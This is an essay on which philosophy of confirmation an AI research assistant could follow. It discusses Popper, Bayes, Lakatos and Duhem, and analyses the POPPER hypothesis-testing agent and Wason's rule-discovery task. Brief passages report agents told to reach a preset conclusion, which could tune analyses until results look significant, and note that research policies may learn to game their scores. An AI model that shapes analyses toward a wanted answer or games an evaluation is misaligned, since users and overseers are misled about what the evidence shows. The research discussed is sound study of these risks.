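# Which Philosophy of Confirmation Should an AI Research Assistant Follow?

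## What does an AI research assistant decide when it weighs evidence?

Evidence confirms a hypothesis when it supports the hypothesis, even without proving it. David Hume usually gets the credit for showing why this relation is hard to define. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Confirmation* (2013) explains that the available facts are usually compatible with many rival hypotheses, so reasoning from evidence can go wrong even when the evidence is true and plentiful. For most of its history the subject concerned human scientists, but it now also concerns AI research assistants (language models with tools such as web search and code execution), because people ask them what the evidence on a question supports. Four accounts of confirmation have rules definite enough to build into such an assistant: falsificationism, Bayesianism, Lakatos's theory of research programmes, and inference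 to the best explanation.

In an invented example, a user asks whether a certain blood-pressure drug also slows memory loss. The assistant finds five trials, of which two report a benefit, two report none, and one stopped early. It can assert outright that the drug slows memory loss, or that it doesn't. It can hedge and answer that the drug probably helps. Or it can withhold judgement, which here means giving no verdict because the evidence doesn't support one, not refusing on safety grounds. An assertion rule specifies which reply to give for each state of the evidence.

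An assistant that always gives the same reply to the same claim on the same evidence follows a rule for weighing evidence, even if nobody has written the rule down. If removing one trial of a drug changes the reply from "probably" to "the trials don't settle it", that trial counted in the drug's favour. If the reply becomes more confident, the trial counted against the drug. Repeating this test for every claim and every body of evidence would produce a table of what supports what, which is a theory of confirmation. Carl Hempel, who pioneered the modern study of confirmation in the 1940s, made a similar point about scientists. As Sprenger (2008) reports in *Hempel and the Paradoxes of Confirmation*, he argued that although scientists seldom state their criteria, this does not show that they have none.

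The table is coarse, because an assistant's reply depends on more than how strongly the evidence supports a claim. Hempel divided testing into three stages: collecting and cleaning the data, judging how the data bear on the hypothesis, and deciding whether to accept it, reject it or suspend judgement. He thought only the second stage was open to logical analysis. The third also depends on how much support one requires, and a cautious assistant may require more for a medical claim than for a claim about medieval pottery. Two assistants with the same theory of confirmation can therefore give different answers.

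Consistency is also harder to achieve than it sounds. "All copper conducts electricity" and "nothing that fails to conduct electricity is copper" are logically equivalent, so whatever supports one should support the other, and an assistant whose verdict changes with the wording fails a minimal test. Nor can a designer simply collect principles that sound right. Sprenger sets out three that do:

- Evidence confirms whatever it logically entails.
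- Support passes down: evidence for a theory is evidence for the theory's consequences.
- Support passes up: evidence for a consequence is evidence for the theory that implies it, as when the bending of starlight in the 1919 eclipse counted in favour of general relativity.

An assistant might accept three principles: evidence confirms whatever it entails, evidence that confirms a claim also confirms any theory that implies the claim, and evidence that confirms a theory also confirms whatever the theory implies. Together, these let any observation E confirm any hypothesis H. E entails itself, so E confirms E by the first principle. "E and H" implies E, so E confirms "E and H" by the second. "E and H" also implies H, so E confirms H by the third. The assistant could then cite the price of tea as evidence of life on Mars. Hempel gave up the second principle. Other philosophers have kept it but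 tried to restrict it to theories whose content is relevant to the evidence.

### Proof and evidence

The assistant doesn't need to weigh evidence for a theorem when a proof checker, a program that verifies each step of a formal proof, has accepted a proof of it. It should assert the theorem. A valid deduction guarantees its conclusion if its premises are true, and no later observation can change whether the conclusion follows from them. Confirmation theory deals with cases that lack this guarantee. Hájek and Joyce write in *Confirmation* that its central task is to understand how evidence can support a hypothesis that it does not logically entail. The drug question is such a case, because no number of trials entails that the drug will help the next patient.

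Deduction still has a part in empirical work, but it runs from hypothesis to evidence. According to hypothetico-deductivism, evidence $e$ confirms a hypothesis $h$, relative to auxiliary assumptions $k$, when $h$ and $k$ together entail $e$ and $k$ alone does not. Evidence disconfirms $h$ when $h$ and $k$ together entail that $e$ is false and $k$ alone does not. The difficulties for this view start with the auxiliary assumptions, which are whatever else one needs to derive a prediction from the hypothesis, such as the assumption that the instrument works.

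### Why the evidence leaves a choice

Evidence underdetermines theory when it is not enough to settle what one should believe. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* gives the example of someone who spends ten dollars on apples at one dollar each and oranges at two. The buyer cannot have bought six oranges, but could have bought one orange and eight apples, or two oranges and six apples. Scientific evidence can also fit several explanations. A correlation between playing violent video games and aggression in children could arise because the games cause aggression, because aggressive children seek out the games, or because bullying causes both. Sometimes more data would settle the question, in which case the underdetermination is transient. Some philosophers make the much stronger claim that certain choices between theories would stay open even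 with all possible evidence, but an assistant rarely needs that claim.

The French physicist Pierre Duhem found a different gap, which appears when a prediction fails. If $h$ and $k$ together entail $e$, and $e$ turns out false, it follows only that $h$ and $k$ are not both true, and logic alone doesn't determine which to give up. Philosophers call this the Duhem problem. Duhem's example was Léon Foucault's experiment on the speed of light in air and in water. The theory that light is a stream of particles implied that light travels faster in water, the wave theory implied the opposite, and the experiment showed that light travels faster in air. Many thought this refuted the particle theory. Duhem replied that it refuted a whole group of assumptions taken together, including some about how a medium acts on the particles, and that physicists could have revised particle optics to fit the result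 if they had wanted to.

When a prediction fails, the fault is sometimes in the theory and sometimes in an auxiliary assumption, as two cases from astronomy show. When Uranus strayed from the orbit that Newton's mechanics predicted, astronomers kept the mechanics and questioned the assumption that there were only seven planets, which led them to Neptune in 1846. When Mercury also strayed from its predicted orbit, they tried the same approach and postulated a planet called Vulcan, but it didn't exist, and the anomaly remained until general relativity explained it. An assistant that always blamed the theory would have discarded Newton's mechanics while it was still productive, and one that always blamed the auxiliary assumptions would have kept looking for Vulcan.

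Philosophers disagree about how far the problem extends. W. V. O. Quine, the American philosopher who revived it in the 1950s, held that one can keep any statement by changing enough others. Duhem claimed less. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pierre Duhem*, he held only that a failed prediction leaves it unclear what has gone wrong, confined the thesis to physics, and declined to follow contemporaries who extended it to history and theology. Later philosophers have mostly sided with the wider reading, and the drug example suggests why. A trial that finds no benefit may mean that the drug does nothing for memory, but it may also mean that the dose was too low, the memory test was insensitive or patients skipped their pills. An assistant that reports the trial as a refutation has in effect ruled out those other explanations.

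### Four rules for making the choice

Karl Popper set out **falsificationism** in *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*. Under this account, a researcher derives predictions that would probably fail if the hypothesis were false, tests them, and rejects the hypothesis if one fails. Popper called a hypothesis corroborated if it had survived serious attempts to refute it, but corroboration does not make a hypothesis probable.

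**Bayesianism** takes its name from the eighteenth-century clergyman Thomas Bayes; Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti gave it its modern form. A Bayesian holds a credence in each hypothesis, a degree of belief between 0 and 1, and revises it by Bayes' theorem:

$$P(H \mid E) = \frac{P(E \mid H)\,P(H)}{P(E)}$$

Here $P(H)$ is the prior, the credence in the hypothesis before the evidence; $P(H \mid E)$ is the posterior, the credence after it; and $P(E \mid H)$ is the likelihood, how probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true. Evidence confirms a hypothesis when it makes the hypothesis more probable. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Confirmation and Induction* gives the example of a positive allergy test, which can confirm that a person has an allergy even if the allergy remains unlikely.

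Imre Lakatos, Popper's colleague in London, proposed appraising **research programmes**. A programme is a series of theories with a hard core of claims that its adherents protect and a belt of auxiliary assumptions that they adjust. Lakatos judged a programme over time by whether these adjustments led to successful novel predictions or merely absorbed failures. *The Duhem Problem* (2018) notes that he made use of Duhem's ambiguity, which lets a programme continue through many difficulties as long as it has an occasional success.

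Gilbert Harman named **inference to the best explanation** in 1965. It means inferring that a hypothesis is true because it would explain the evidence better than any rival would. Harman adds that one must first be able to reject the rivals, in a statement reproduced in The Information Philosopher's *Inference to the Best Explanation*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on abduction, another name for this kind of inference, reports wide agreement that people reason this way and continuing controversy over whether they should.

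The four rules can lead to different answers to a historical question, such as whether Richard III ordered the deaths of the princes in the Tower, his two nephews who disappeared in 1483. They can also differ on a statistical question, such as whether a higher minimum wage cuts teenage employment in a given dataset, and on a theoretical one, such as whether dark matter explains the missing mass in galaxies or the theory of gravity needs modifying.

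### Where a designer can install a rule

A developer can state a norm of evidence in written principles that the model learns to follow, an approach the philosopher Michele Loi has argued for. Training can also instil a norm without written principles, by rewarding some ways of answering over others. A user or a company can put one in the prompt. A scaffold (the prompts, tools and control loop that turn a model into an agent) can enforce one as a procedure, for example by blocking a conclusion until the agent has run a test that could have refuted it. Finally, an external statistical tool can weigh the evidence itself and give the model a number.

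An AI tool that chooses between hypotheses relies on a philosophy of confirmation. *The Use of AI-Robotic Systems for Scientific Discovery* (Gower, Korovin and colleagues, 2024) describes one criterion, minimum message length, which selects the hypothesis $H$ with the smallest total $I(H) + I(D \mid H)$, where $D$ is the data and $I$ is information in bits, the negative base-2 logarithm of probability. A complicated hypothesis has a larger first term, so it is chosen over a simpler one only if it reduces the second term by more than it adds to the first. Minimizing this total is equivalent to maximizing the posterior probability in Bayes' theorem, with a prior that favors simpler hypotheses.

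Leaving all five places empty does not make an assistant neutral. Gower and colleagues, who build robot scientists (laboratory systems that choose and run their own experiments), argue that such a system must either have values for comparing theories or depend on human evaluation. A language model picks up such values from human writing, which they consider a risk because outsiders know little about the training and cannot interrogate the result. An assistant may also fail to follow a norm it has been given, since some agents collect evidence and then ignore it.

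### The debate before language models

Philosophers were already arguing over the methods of AI systems in the 1990s and early 2000s. Their main example was the Bayesian network, a diagram of arrows from causes to effects, with a table of probabilities for each variable given its direct causes. The diagram implies that certain variables are statistically independent of one another once others are known, which makes large calculations manageable. In *Artificial Intelligence and Scientific Method* (1996) and *Handling Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence, and the Bayesian Controversy* (2004), Donald Gillies asked what such systems meant for the dispute between Bayesians and their critics. He recommended a Popperian supplement, in which researchers build the network from experts' causal knowledge, test each independence it implies against data, and revise the network when one fails. AI researchers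 also worked this way in practice. Imperial College London's *Probabilistic Inference* describes a similar design method, developed with philosophers at King's College London.

Hartmann (2004), in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Methodological Implications*, agreed that the procedure works where causal knowledge is reliable and variables are few, as in Gillies's medical example. With many variables, there may not be enough computing power to test every independence. Hartmann also argued that a Bayesian does not need Popper's help to falsify a network. If the data are impossible given a network, then $P(\text{data} \mid \text{network}) = 0$, and by Bayes' theorem the network's posterior probability is also zero. He conceded that this does not show which assumption is false, so the Duhem problem remains. In addition, a statistical model seldom makes a finite sample impossible, only improbable.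 In that case the Bayesian needs rival networks to compare, while the Popperian needs a cut-off for rejection.

Gillies and Hartmann also disagreed about general laws. Gillies argued that nobody can win a bet on "all ravens are black", because a single white raven would lose the bet and no number of black ones would win it. On this view, the law should have probability zero, and no evidence could raise a prior of zero. A Bayesian assistant would then have nothing useful to report about any law of nature. Hartmann replied that if the law has probability zero, its denial has probability one, so Gillies should stake everything he owns on the existence of a non-black raven. This is a good reply because it shows that something is wrong with reading credences directly off such bets, though it doesn't establish what prior a law should have.

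Hartmann's most useful point for a designer is that scientists should withhold judgement and look for more evidence when they have too little to judge a hypothesis. Popperians overlook this case by assuming that a hypothesis either passes or fails a test, and Bayesians by assuming that one can always decide which hypothesis to accept. A Bayesian can answer that a credence of 0.5 doesn't commit anyone to a verdict. But the user wants a reply, and Bayes' theorem doesn't specify which reply a given credence warrants.

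His broader thesis was that AI has no bearing on the philosophical controversy. Engineers liked Bayesian networks because they were easy to apply and the alternatives were undeveloped, and such popularity is no argument for a theory of confirmation. The Popperian philosopher David Miller, on the other side of the controversy, was as dismissive, holding in *Machine Guessing I* that machine learning sheds little light on the problem of induction. Williamson (2004), in *A Dynamic Interaction Between Machine Learning and the Philosophy of Science*, took a middle position. He disagreed with Kevin Korb, who thought the two fields were fundamentally one, because philosophers want reliable conclusions and engineers want methods that run in reasonable time. But he argued that ideas pass between the fields in both directions. Philosophical work on causation contributed to Bayesian networks, which then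 revived the philosophy of causation. Combining the two camps' approaches, he advised starting from the network that best represents present knowledge, even though its independence assumptions often fail, and refining it as data come in.

Gillies's later *Deep Learning and Knowledge* (2024) treats neural networks as a form of induction by computer, which yields know-how but generally no rationale. The ancients observed countless times that day follows night within twenty-four hours, but the rule fails near the poles. Astronomical theory corrected the rule and gave it indirect support from tides and pendulums. On this view, an assistant that only extrapolates from past cases lacks one of the main sources of confirmation, however many cases it has processed.

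Krenn and Champion (2026), in *Philosophy of Autonomous Science*, make the most direct proposal for settling the matter by experiment. They set out ten questions for a new field that would turn the aims of science into objectives a machine can compute. In the ninth, they name Popper, Lakatos and Paul Feyerabend, who argued against any fixed scientific method, and suggest writing rules of research as policies, running the policies in simulated worlds, and scoring them by the quality of what they discover. Mario Krenn, a physicist whose programs design quantum experiments, reports that a philosopher's account of scientific understanding led his group to an algorithm whose solutions people could grasp and reuse, though this is a single success and concerns understanding rather than confirmation.

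This would answer Hartmann's complaint about popularity, because a simulation's builder knows the true laws and can check which policy finds them. Krenn and Champion acknowledge that policies may learn to game the score, and they allow for selecting a varied set of policies instead of one winner. Choosing the worlds is a harder problem. If the builders give every simulated world simple laws, policies that favour simplicity will win, and that result will be evidence about the real world only to the extent that the real world's laws are simple too.

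## How would an assistant behave if its task were to refute hypotheses?

An assistant that followed Karl Popper's falsificationism would look for the observations most likely to refute a hypothesis, then report which of these tests the hypothesis had survived. One research group has built a system on this idea and named it after Popper, though in one respect it does the opposite of what he recommended.

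### Popper's argument

"All copper conducts electricity" covers every piece of copper, past and future. A million conducting samples don't entail it, but one sample that fails to conduct contradicts it. If a hypothesis $H$ entails a prediction $e$, then a false $e$ shows that $H$ is false, while a true $e$ doesn't settle whether $H$ is true, since other hypotheses may entail $e$ too. The asymmetry is reversed for claims that something exists. One specimen proves that black swans exist, but no finite search proves that they don't.

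Most philosophers accept this logic but add that the copper law at least becomes more probable when samples conduct. Popper rejected the claim about probability in *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*. He thought the difficulties of inductive logic were insurmountable and set out to describe science without it.

Popper also thought that scientists shouldn't aim for highly probable hypotheses. A more specific claim can be wrong in more ways, so $P(A \wedge B) \le P(A)$. "This drug affects memory" is more probable than "this drug halves memory loss within a year in people over 65", but the second claim is more useful and much easier to refute. An assistant that tried to make its statements as probable as possible would tend to say very little. Popper therefore preferred bold hypotheses, which rule out many possible observations, and wanted scientists to try as hard as they could to refute them.

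Evidence that agrees with a hypothesis gives it little support if no possible evidence could have contradicted it. Popper's example in *Science as Falsification* is astrology, which has a huge stock of supporting observations drawn from horoscopes and biographies. Popper also separated conceiving an idea, which he left to psychology, from testing it. On this view, the origin of a hypothesis doesn't matter, and one from a language model deserves the same treatment as one from a Nobel laureate.

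Corroboration, in Popper's sense, is a report on past tests and promises nothing about the next one.

### What the assistant would assert

An assistant whose task was to refute hypotheses would say outright when a hypothesis had failed a test. Otherwise it would list the tests the hypothesis had survived and say how demanding they were, but it would never add that the hypothesis was therefore probably true. It would withhold judgement on any claim that no observation could count against.

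A Popperian assistant reviewing the five trials of the blood-pressure drug would first ask what results the hypothesis rules out. "The drug slows memory loss" rules out almost nothing, because it would be true even if the effect were too small for any trial to detect. The assistant would need a more precise version, such as "the drug cuts the yearly decline by at least a quarter." It could then report that this version survived the two trials that found a benefit but failed the two that found none, and that these failures count against it unless the dose or the memory test was at fault. It could also report that the trial that stopped early didn't test this version.

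Wesley Salmon, an American philosopher of science, objected that if corroboration gives no information about the future, we have no reason to prefer a well-tested theory to an untested one when making a prediction. Popper answered that it is rational to act on the best-tested theory because nothing better is available, even though no argument shows that it will keep working. That answer may satisfy a physicist, but it is less helpful to a patient who asks whether to take the drug. The patient wants to know what will probably happen, and the assistant can't give that estimate under its rule.

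### Severity

Deborah Mayo, an American philosopher of statistics, has given Popper's idea its most developed modern form. She holds that data are evidence for a claim only if the claim has passed a severe test. A claim passes such a test if the data agree with it and the test would very likely have produced a result that agreed less well if the claim were false. Severity depends on the whole procedure that produced the result, including how many analyses were tried. Unlike Popper, Mayo treats passing a severe test as positive evidence for the claim. Like him, she does not convert this into a probability that the claim is true.

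In *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments*, Fa and Culjak (2026) gave two AI agents the same American health survey. They told one to find that people with more vitamin D in their blood have fewer depressive symptoms, and the other to find no such link. Both agents could vary defensible choices, such as whom to exclude and what to adjust for. The first found that depression scores were 0.045 points lower for every extra 10 nanomoles of vitamin D per litre (95% confidence interval 0.023 to 0.068 points lower, p = 0.0006).

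This result appears to test some claims much better than others. If the true difference were only 0.02 points, an analysis this precise would have given a smaller estimate about 98% of the time, so the claim that the difference exceeds 0.02 has a severity of about 0.98. The claim that it exceeds 0.06 has a severity below 0.1. But these figures assume that the agent ran a single analysis planned in advance. This agent was told to find a link and could change the analysis until it did, so it might well have found one even in data that contained none. If so, the real severity is low.

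The second agent reported no association, with a p-value of 0.855. The two conclusions, which Fa and Culjak call conflicting, conflict less than they appear to. In the first agent's units, the second agent's interval runs from 0.05 points lower to 0.06 points higher, which includes the first agent's estimate. The second analysis was too imprecise to rule out the link that the first one found. An assistant that checked severity would notice this and would not report the second result as a refutation.

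### A system named after Popper

Huang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications*, built a system called POPPER that tests hypotheses written in ordinary language. A user supplies a hypothesis such as "Gene ZAP70 regulates the production of interleukin-2", a protein that immune cells use as a signal. The system pairs it with a null hypothesis, that the gene does not regulate interleukin-2, and then works in rounds:

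1. A design agent proposes something measurable that bears on the hypothesis, along with a narrower null hypothesis to test. It sees the names and descriptions of the columns in a database but not the data, and it criticises and revises its own proposal.
2. A second language model scores the proposal for relevance, and the system discards it if the score is too low.
3. An execution agent writes and runs the code for a statistical test and returns a p-value.
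4. The system converts the p-value into an e-value and multiplies it into a running total.
5. If the total reaches $1/\alpha$, where $\alpha$ is the tolerated rate of false alarms, the system rejects the main null hypothesis and declares the user's hypothesis validated. If not, it starts another round, up to a limit of three or five tests in the main experiments.

The fourth step deals with the way false alarms accumulate over repeated tests. A researcher who runs five independent tests of true null hypotheses, each with a 10% false-alarm rate, has a 41% chance of at least one false alarm. An e-value is a non-negative number whose average is at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true. It works like the payout on a one-pound bet against the null hypothesis, at odds that give the bettor no advantage if the null is true. Multiplying e-values is like staking the whole payout on the next bet. A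 bettor who starts with one pound and never has an advantage has at most a 10% chance of ever reaching ten pounds, however they decide when to stop. With $\alpha = 0.1$, POPPER rejects the null hypothesis when the product of the e-values reaches ten.

The conversion formula is

$$e = \kappa\, p^{\kappa - 1}, \qquad 0 < \kappa < 1.$$

If the null hypothesis is true, an exact p-value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and the average of $e$ is $\int_0^1 \kappa\, p^{\kappa-1}\,dp = 1$, as the definition requires. With $\kappa = 0.5$, the formula becomes $e = 1/(2\sqrt{p})$. A p-value of 0.25 then leaves the total unchanged, a smaller one raises it, and a larger one lowers it, at worst halving it when $p = 1$. The drawback of being free to stop at any time is that a single test reaches the threshold of 10 only if its p-value is 0.0025 or less.

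In the ZAP70 example, the first test asked whether the gene's protein physically interacts with proteins in the interleukin-2 pathway, and returned a p-value of 1.0. The second looked for correlated activity across tissues and returned 0.0088. The third, on genetic variants, has only a dash in place of a p-value. The fourth, on rare mutations and immune traits, returned 0.00047. Huang and colleagues give a final total of 30.78, well above 10. The sum works only if the missing third result counts as $p = 1$:

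$$0.5 \times 5.33 \times 0.5 \times 23.06 \approx 30.7$$

Rounding in the p-values accounts for the small remaining gap. Leaving out the third round would give about 61. In the log for another gene, LCP2, the execution agent returned a default p-value of 1 for a test it treated as impossible to run, which confirms this reading. Halving the total in such cases is cautious and doesn't threaten the error guarantee. But it records a failed prediction and a test that never happened as the same thing, and a Popperian report would have to distinguish them.

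### Three assumptions behind the guarantee

Huang and colleagues prove that, under three assumptions, the system validates a hypothesis with probability at most $\alpha$ when its null hypothesis is true. Their logs give reason to doubt two of these assumptions.

The first assumption is that if the main null hypothesis is true, so is every narrower null the agent tests. The LCP2 run violates this assumption. After three rounds, the total was about 0.4. The fourth test, of whether LCP2 is more active in immune tissue than elsewhere, returned a p-value of 0.00008 and raised the total to 22.7, so the verdict depends entirely on that test. But a gene can be active in immune tissue for many reasons, most of them unrelated to regulating interleukin-2. In a run on another gene, RAB39A, the design agent rejected almost the same test for this reason. The relevance check is supposed to catch such cases,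 but its prompt is mainly about how strongly a test bears on the hypothesis, not whether the main null implies the narrower one.

The second assumption requires each e-value to be valid given the data the system has already used. It also requires the models' training to be independent of the data, which is hard to establish for public databases that many published papers discuss. In the run on the gene GRAP2, all four tests used the same table of gene activity, and three measured much the same correlation between GRAP2 and interleukin-2. Multiplying the results gave 20.9, compared with 2.8 for the first test alone, but this treats one piece of evidence as though it were several.

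The third assumption is that the decision to stop depends only on data already seen. POPPER meets it by stopping when the running total crosses the threshold or the tests run out.

### How well it performs

Huang and colleagues measured false alarms by shuffling columns of data so that the hypotheses no longer held. They measured power, the share of true hypotheses that a system validates, on 86 published findings from the DiscoveryBench collection and on two sets of 20 genes that laboratory screens had linked to the immune signals interleukin-2 or interferon-gamma. They tolerated a false-alarm rate of 10%.

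| System | False alarms: DiscoveryBench | Interleukin-2 | Interferon-gamma | Power: DiscoveryBench | Interleukin-2 | Interferon-gamma |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| POPPER | 10.3% | 8.2% | 8.5% | 63.8% | 58.0% | 59.1% |
| POPPER without the relevance check | 13.4% | 34.0% | 30.0% | 61.0% | 89.7% | 71.7% |
| POPPER with Fisher's method of combining p-values | 31.1% | 26.4% | 17.3% | 74.1% | 80.0% | 65.0% |
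| Ordinary coding agent (ReAct) | 7.8% | 0% | 0% | 38.3% | 1.0% | 2.0% |

Removing either the e-values or the relevance check pushes false alarms well above the limit on the gene tasks. The underlying model matters as much. These figures come from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model. With the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku, the false-alarm rate on the interleukin-2 task was 78%, so the theorem gives no protection when the agent proposes poor tests. Shuffled data are also easier to handle than real data, because shuffling removes any tendency for two genes to be active in the same tissues, whatever its cause. A test like the one that decided the LCP2 case would therefore probably look safer in this evaluation than it is.

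Nine computational biologists worked on 18 of the interleukin-2 tasks, nine with true hypotheses and nine with false ones. POPPER's power and false-alarm rate were close to theirs, and it finished 9.7 times faster while running 2.5 times as many statistical tests. The gain in speed is much better established than the similarity in accuracy. With nine tasks of each kind, one mistake changes the power or false-alarm rate by eleven percentage points, so a large difference in skill could easily go undetected.

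Huang and colleagues also sorted 128 failed runs by cause. The agent misread a p-value in 36% of them, chose an ineffective test in 28%, and broke the link between the main null hypothesis and the narrower one in 17%. They found one hallucination and no deliberate hunting for significance. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI scientists, similarly concludes that agents have automated the calculation of p-values but not the judgement of whether a test is appropriate.

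### Does the system do what Popper recommended?

POPPER tries to refute the null hypothesis, and when it succeeds it counts the user's hypothesis as validated. Karl Popper would have tried to refute the user's hypothesis itself. The difference shows in the design agent's prompt, where a good falsification test "should serve as a strong evidence for the main hypothesis". The closing summary of the GRAP2 run reports that the tests "failed to falsify the primary hypothesis", although they had in fact rejected the null hypothesis.

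Targeting the null hypothesis is partly defensible. "ZAP70 regulates interleukin-2" comes close to claiming that an effect of some size exists under some conditions, and no finite set of data can refute such a claim. "ZAP70 has no effect" is more precise, which makes it the natural target. If the first assumption holds, rejecting this null hypothesis follows the pattern of Popper's logic. The main null hypothesis implies the narrower one, so if the narrower one is false, the main one is too.

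But even on this defence, the user's hypothesis never runs a serious risk. A failed prediction can at most halve the total, while a single p-value of 0.000001 multiplies it by 500. The ZAP70 hypothesis failed its first test and was still validated. The prompt for the final summary also instructs the model to answer "False" whenever the tests fail to reject the null hypothesis, which treats a lack of evidence as a refutation. At 58% power, the system would call 42% of the true interleukin-2 hypotheses false. Under Popper's rule, the assistant would instead report that the hypothesis had not yet faced a test it could fail.

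An assistant designed to refute hypotheses could keep most of the same statistical method. It would first make the user's hypothesis specific enough to fail, for example "disabling ZAP70 in human T cells cuts interleukin-2 output by at least half". That claim would replace the null hypothesis in the calculation, so the e-values would accumulate against it and $\alpha$ would limit the chance of refuting it wrongly. The assistant would choose experiments with enough power to detect if the claim is false, and would check in advance that the instruments and code worked. It would give one of three verdicts instead of two: refuted, survived these tests, or not yet tested.

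*How a Prediction Dies* (Lei and Lei, 2026) describes a case close to this. On AITRAP, a platform where AI agents explore research problems and register claims about one another's behaviour, one claim predicted that most links between different problem areas would attach to a single line of work. Challenges from other participants forced the claim's author to define the terms, set a threshold of 50%, and agree to judge the claim once there were at least 20 links. Only 9 of 79 links attached to that line of work, and the author declared the claim refuted. A first run of the analysis had reported 0 of 79 because of a programming error, which the author caught by checking the program against nine links whose status was already known. Lei and Lei suspect that a change in the platform's rewards caused the result, but the claim's author didn't use that explanation to save the claim. This is only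 one case, and the claim's author settled some definitions after seeing part of the data.

### Breaking a finding or opening it to rebuttal

Two proposals from 2026 apply falsification to AI assistants in different ways. Fa and Culjak want agents to attack their own findings. An agent that can produce a polished analysis with almost no effort can just as easily produce the best attempts to refute it, so they would treat a result as incomplete without such an attempt. They consider POPPER a good start but criticise it for only reanalysing existing data. In their view, trying more models on the same data mostly adds plausible stories, whereas a new experiment can eliminate some. Until someone runs such an experiment, they want agents to present their findings in the empirical sciences as hypotheses.

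In *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, a 2026 paper from Google DeepMind and Google Research, Marchal, Chan and colleagues want assistants to make their claims easy for other people to challenge. In their "falsifiability pipeline", an assistant provides an audit trail of its evidence, its tools and its criteria for vetting sources. On request, it also states how much weight it gave to conflicting evidence and under what conditions its conclusion would no longer hold. They warn that current models often produce a plausible explanation for an answer they had already chosen, so the trail has to show how the assistant actually reached its conclusion.

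The second proposal applies to more questions. Nobody can run an experiment on the princes in the Tower, but an assistant can say which document, if found, would change its verdict. The proposal is also easier to satisfy trivially, because an assistant can name a condition that nobody will ever check. Some recent work tries to prevent this by requiring detail in advance. In the debate system of *Multi-Agent Debate for Belief Optimization in Defeasible Domains* (2026), every claim must come with at least one prediction and the results that would count as confirming and refuting it. *What Proves You Wrong* (2026) scores language models on research proposals that must include a minimal controlled experiment and both kinds of outcome.

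*From Prose to Properties* (2026) describes a tool that turns the claims in research reports into properties that a program can test against the reported evidence. The tool produced a verdict for 40 claims, 16.5% of the total, and eight of the 40 contradicted their own evidence. One in five is a high failure rate for such an easy test, which suggests that routine attempts at refutation would be worthwhile. However, the low coverage suggests that an assistant limited to claims it can test mechanically would withhold judgement most of the time.

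### Theories with known anomalies

The main objection to falsificationism is that scientists often keep a theory that conflicts with an observation, and are right to. The first calculations from Newton's theory of gravity gave only about half the observed rate at which the moon's orbit slowly turns. In 1747 the French mathematician Alexis Clairaut proposed changing the law of gravity to fit. Two years later he found that the law was fine and the calculation's approximations had been too crude. In 2011, physicists in Italy reported neutrinos that seemed to travel faster than light. Almost nobody gave up relativity, and the team later found a badly connected cable. An assistant that rejected a theory at the first failed prediction would have been wrong both times.

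A falsificationist can reply that Popper never recommended this. He knew that logic allows people to save a theory by blaming something else, so he proposed rules for how scientists should behave. A single observation doesn't refute a theory, because refutation requires an effect that others can reproduce. Scientists may change an auxiliary assumption to rescue a theory, but only if the change makes the theory easier to test. Postulating Neptune to explain the orbit of Uranus was acceptable because astronomers could work out where to look for the new planet, whereas blaming some unknown influence would have given them nothing to look for. Popper also accepted that scientists should defend a theory with some stubbornness, since otherwise nobody would find out how good it was.

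The reply works, but it changes the rule from "reject the theory when a prediction fails" to "reject it when the failure is reproducible and no testable repair is in sight". Popper gave no precise measure of how long to look for a repair, and Lakatos tried to supply one with his research programmes. An assistant can avoid this problem more easily than a scientist can, because it doesn't have to decide what to work on next. In 2011 it could have said that the neutrino result contradicted relativity if the timing was right, that the timing was less well tested than relativity, and that a second laboratory could settle the matter by repeating the measurement.

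## Do language models try to refute their own guesses, and can they be taught to?

An assistant designed to refute hypotheses needs a language model that picks tests its current guess could fail. Psychologists have studied whether people pick such tests since 1960, using a task in which people try examples to find a hidden rule, and researchers have recently given versions of it to language models. Like people, most of the models mainly try examples that fit their guess. Instructions borrowed from psychology help some models find more of the rules, but it is less clear that they improve because they try to refute their guesses more often.

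### Wason's number task

The psychologist Peter Wason told 29 students that the numbers 2, 4, 6 obeyed a rule, and asked them to discover it (*On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task*, 1960). The students wrote down triples of their own, with a reason for each, and Wason said whether each triple obeyed the rule. He asked them to announce a rule only when they felt highly confident of it. The rule was "three numbers in increasing order".

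Six students were right at their first announcement, and 21 eventually announced the right rule. Most of those who were wrong at first had announced a narrower rule, such as "increasing by two". Before their first announcement, the six had tried an average of eight triples, while those who were wrong had tried fewer than four. Wason also counted how many triples conflicted with a student's stated reasons and how many agreed with them. The ratio of conflicting to agreeing triples averaged 1.79 for the six and 0.24 for the 22 who first announced a wrong rule. Fifteen of those 22 hadn't tried any conflicting triples.

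One student tried 8, 10, 12; 14, 16, 18; 20, 22, 24; and 1, 3, 5, then announced that each number was two more than the last. When Wason said this was wrong, she announced three more rules, all of which said in different words that the steps are equal. Then she tried 1, 4, 9, where the steps are unequal. That sequence fit the rule, and she gave the right answer. Wason thought that the task called for the attitude Popper recommended, and that few intelligent adults showed it unprompted.

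### When an example that fits can refute

Klayman and Ha (1987), in *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing*, argued that Wason's task makes a sensible strategy look foolish. They call a test positive if the guess predicts that the example will obey the rule, and negative if the guess predicts that it won't. Suppose the guess is "increasing by two". Which kind of test can refute it depends on the true rule:

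- If the rule is "increasing numbers", the guess is too narrow. Positive tests such as 6, 8, 10 always get a yes, because every triple that fits the guess also obeys the rule. The negative test 2, 4, 7 gets a yes too, and that refutes the guess.
- If the rule is "consecutive even numbers", the guess is too broad. The positive test 1, 3, 5 gets a no, which refutes the guess. No negative test can do this, because a triple that doesn't increase by two can't be a run of consecutive even numbers, so the answer is always the no that the guess predicted.
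- If the rule is "three even numbers", the two overlap, and either kind of test can work. The positive test 1, 3, 5 gets a no and the negative test 4, 6, 2 gets a yes.

Even when the guess is too narrow, many negative tests don't reveal the error. If the true rule is "increasing numbers" and the guess is "increasing by two", 6, 4, 2 fits neither, so the answer "no" is consistent with the guess.

"Seeking disconfirmation" can therefore mean trying examples that the guess says will fail, or trying examples that are likely to prove the guess wrong. Popper recommended the second. Wason chose a rule for which the two coincide.

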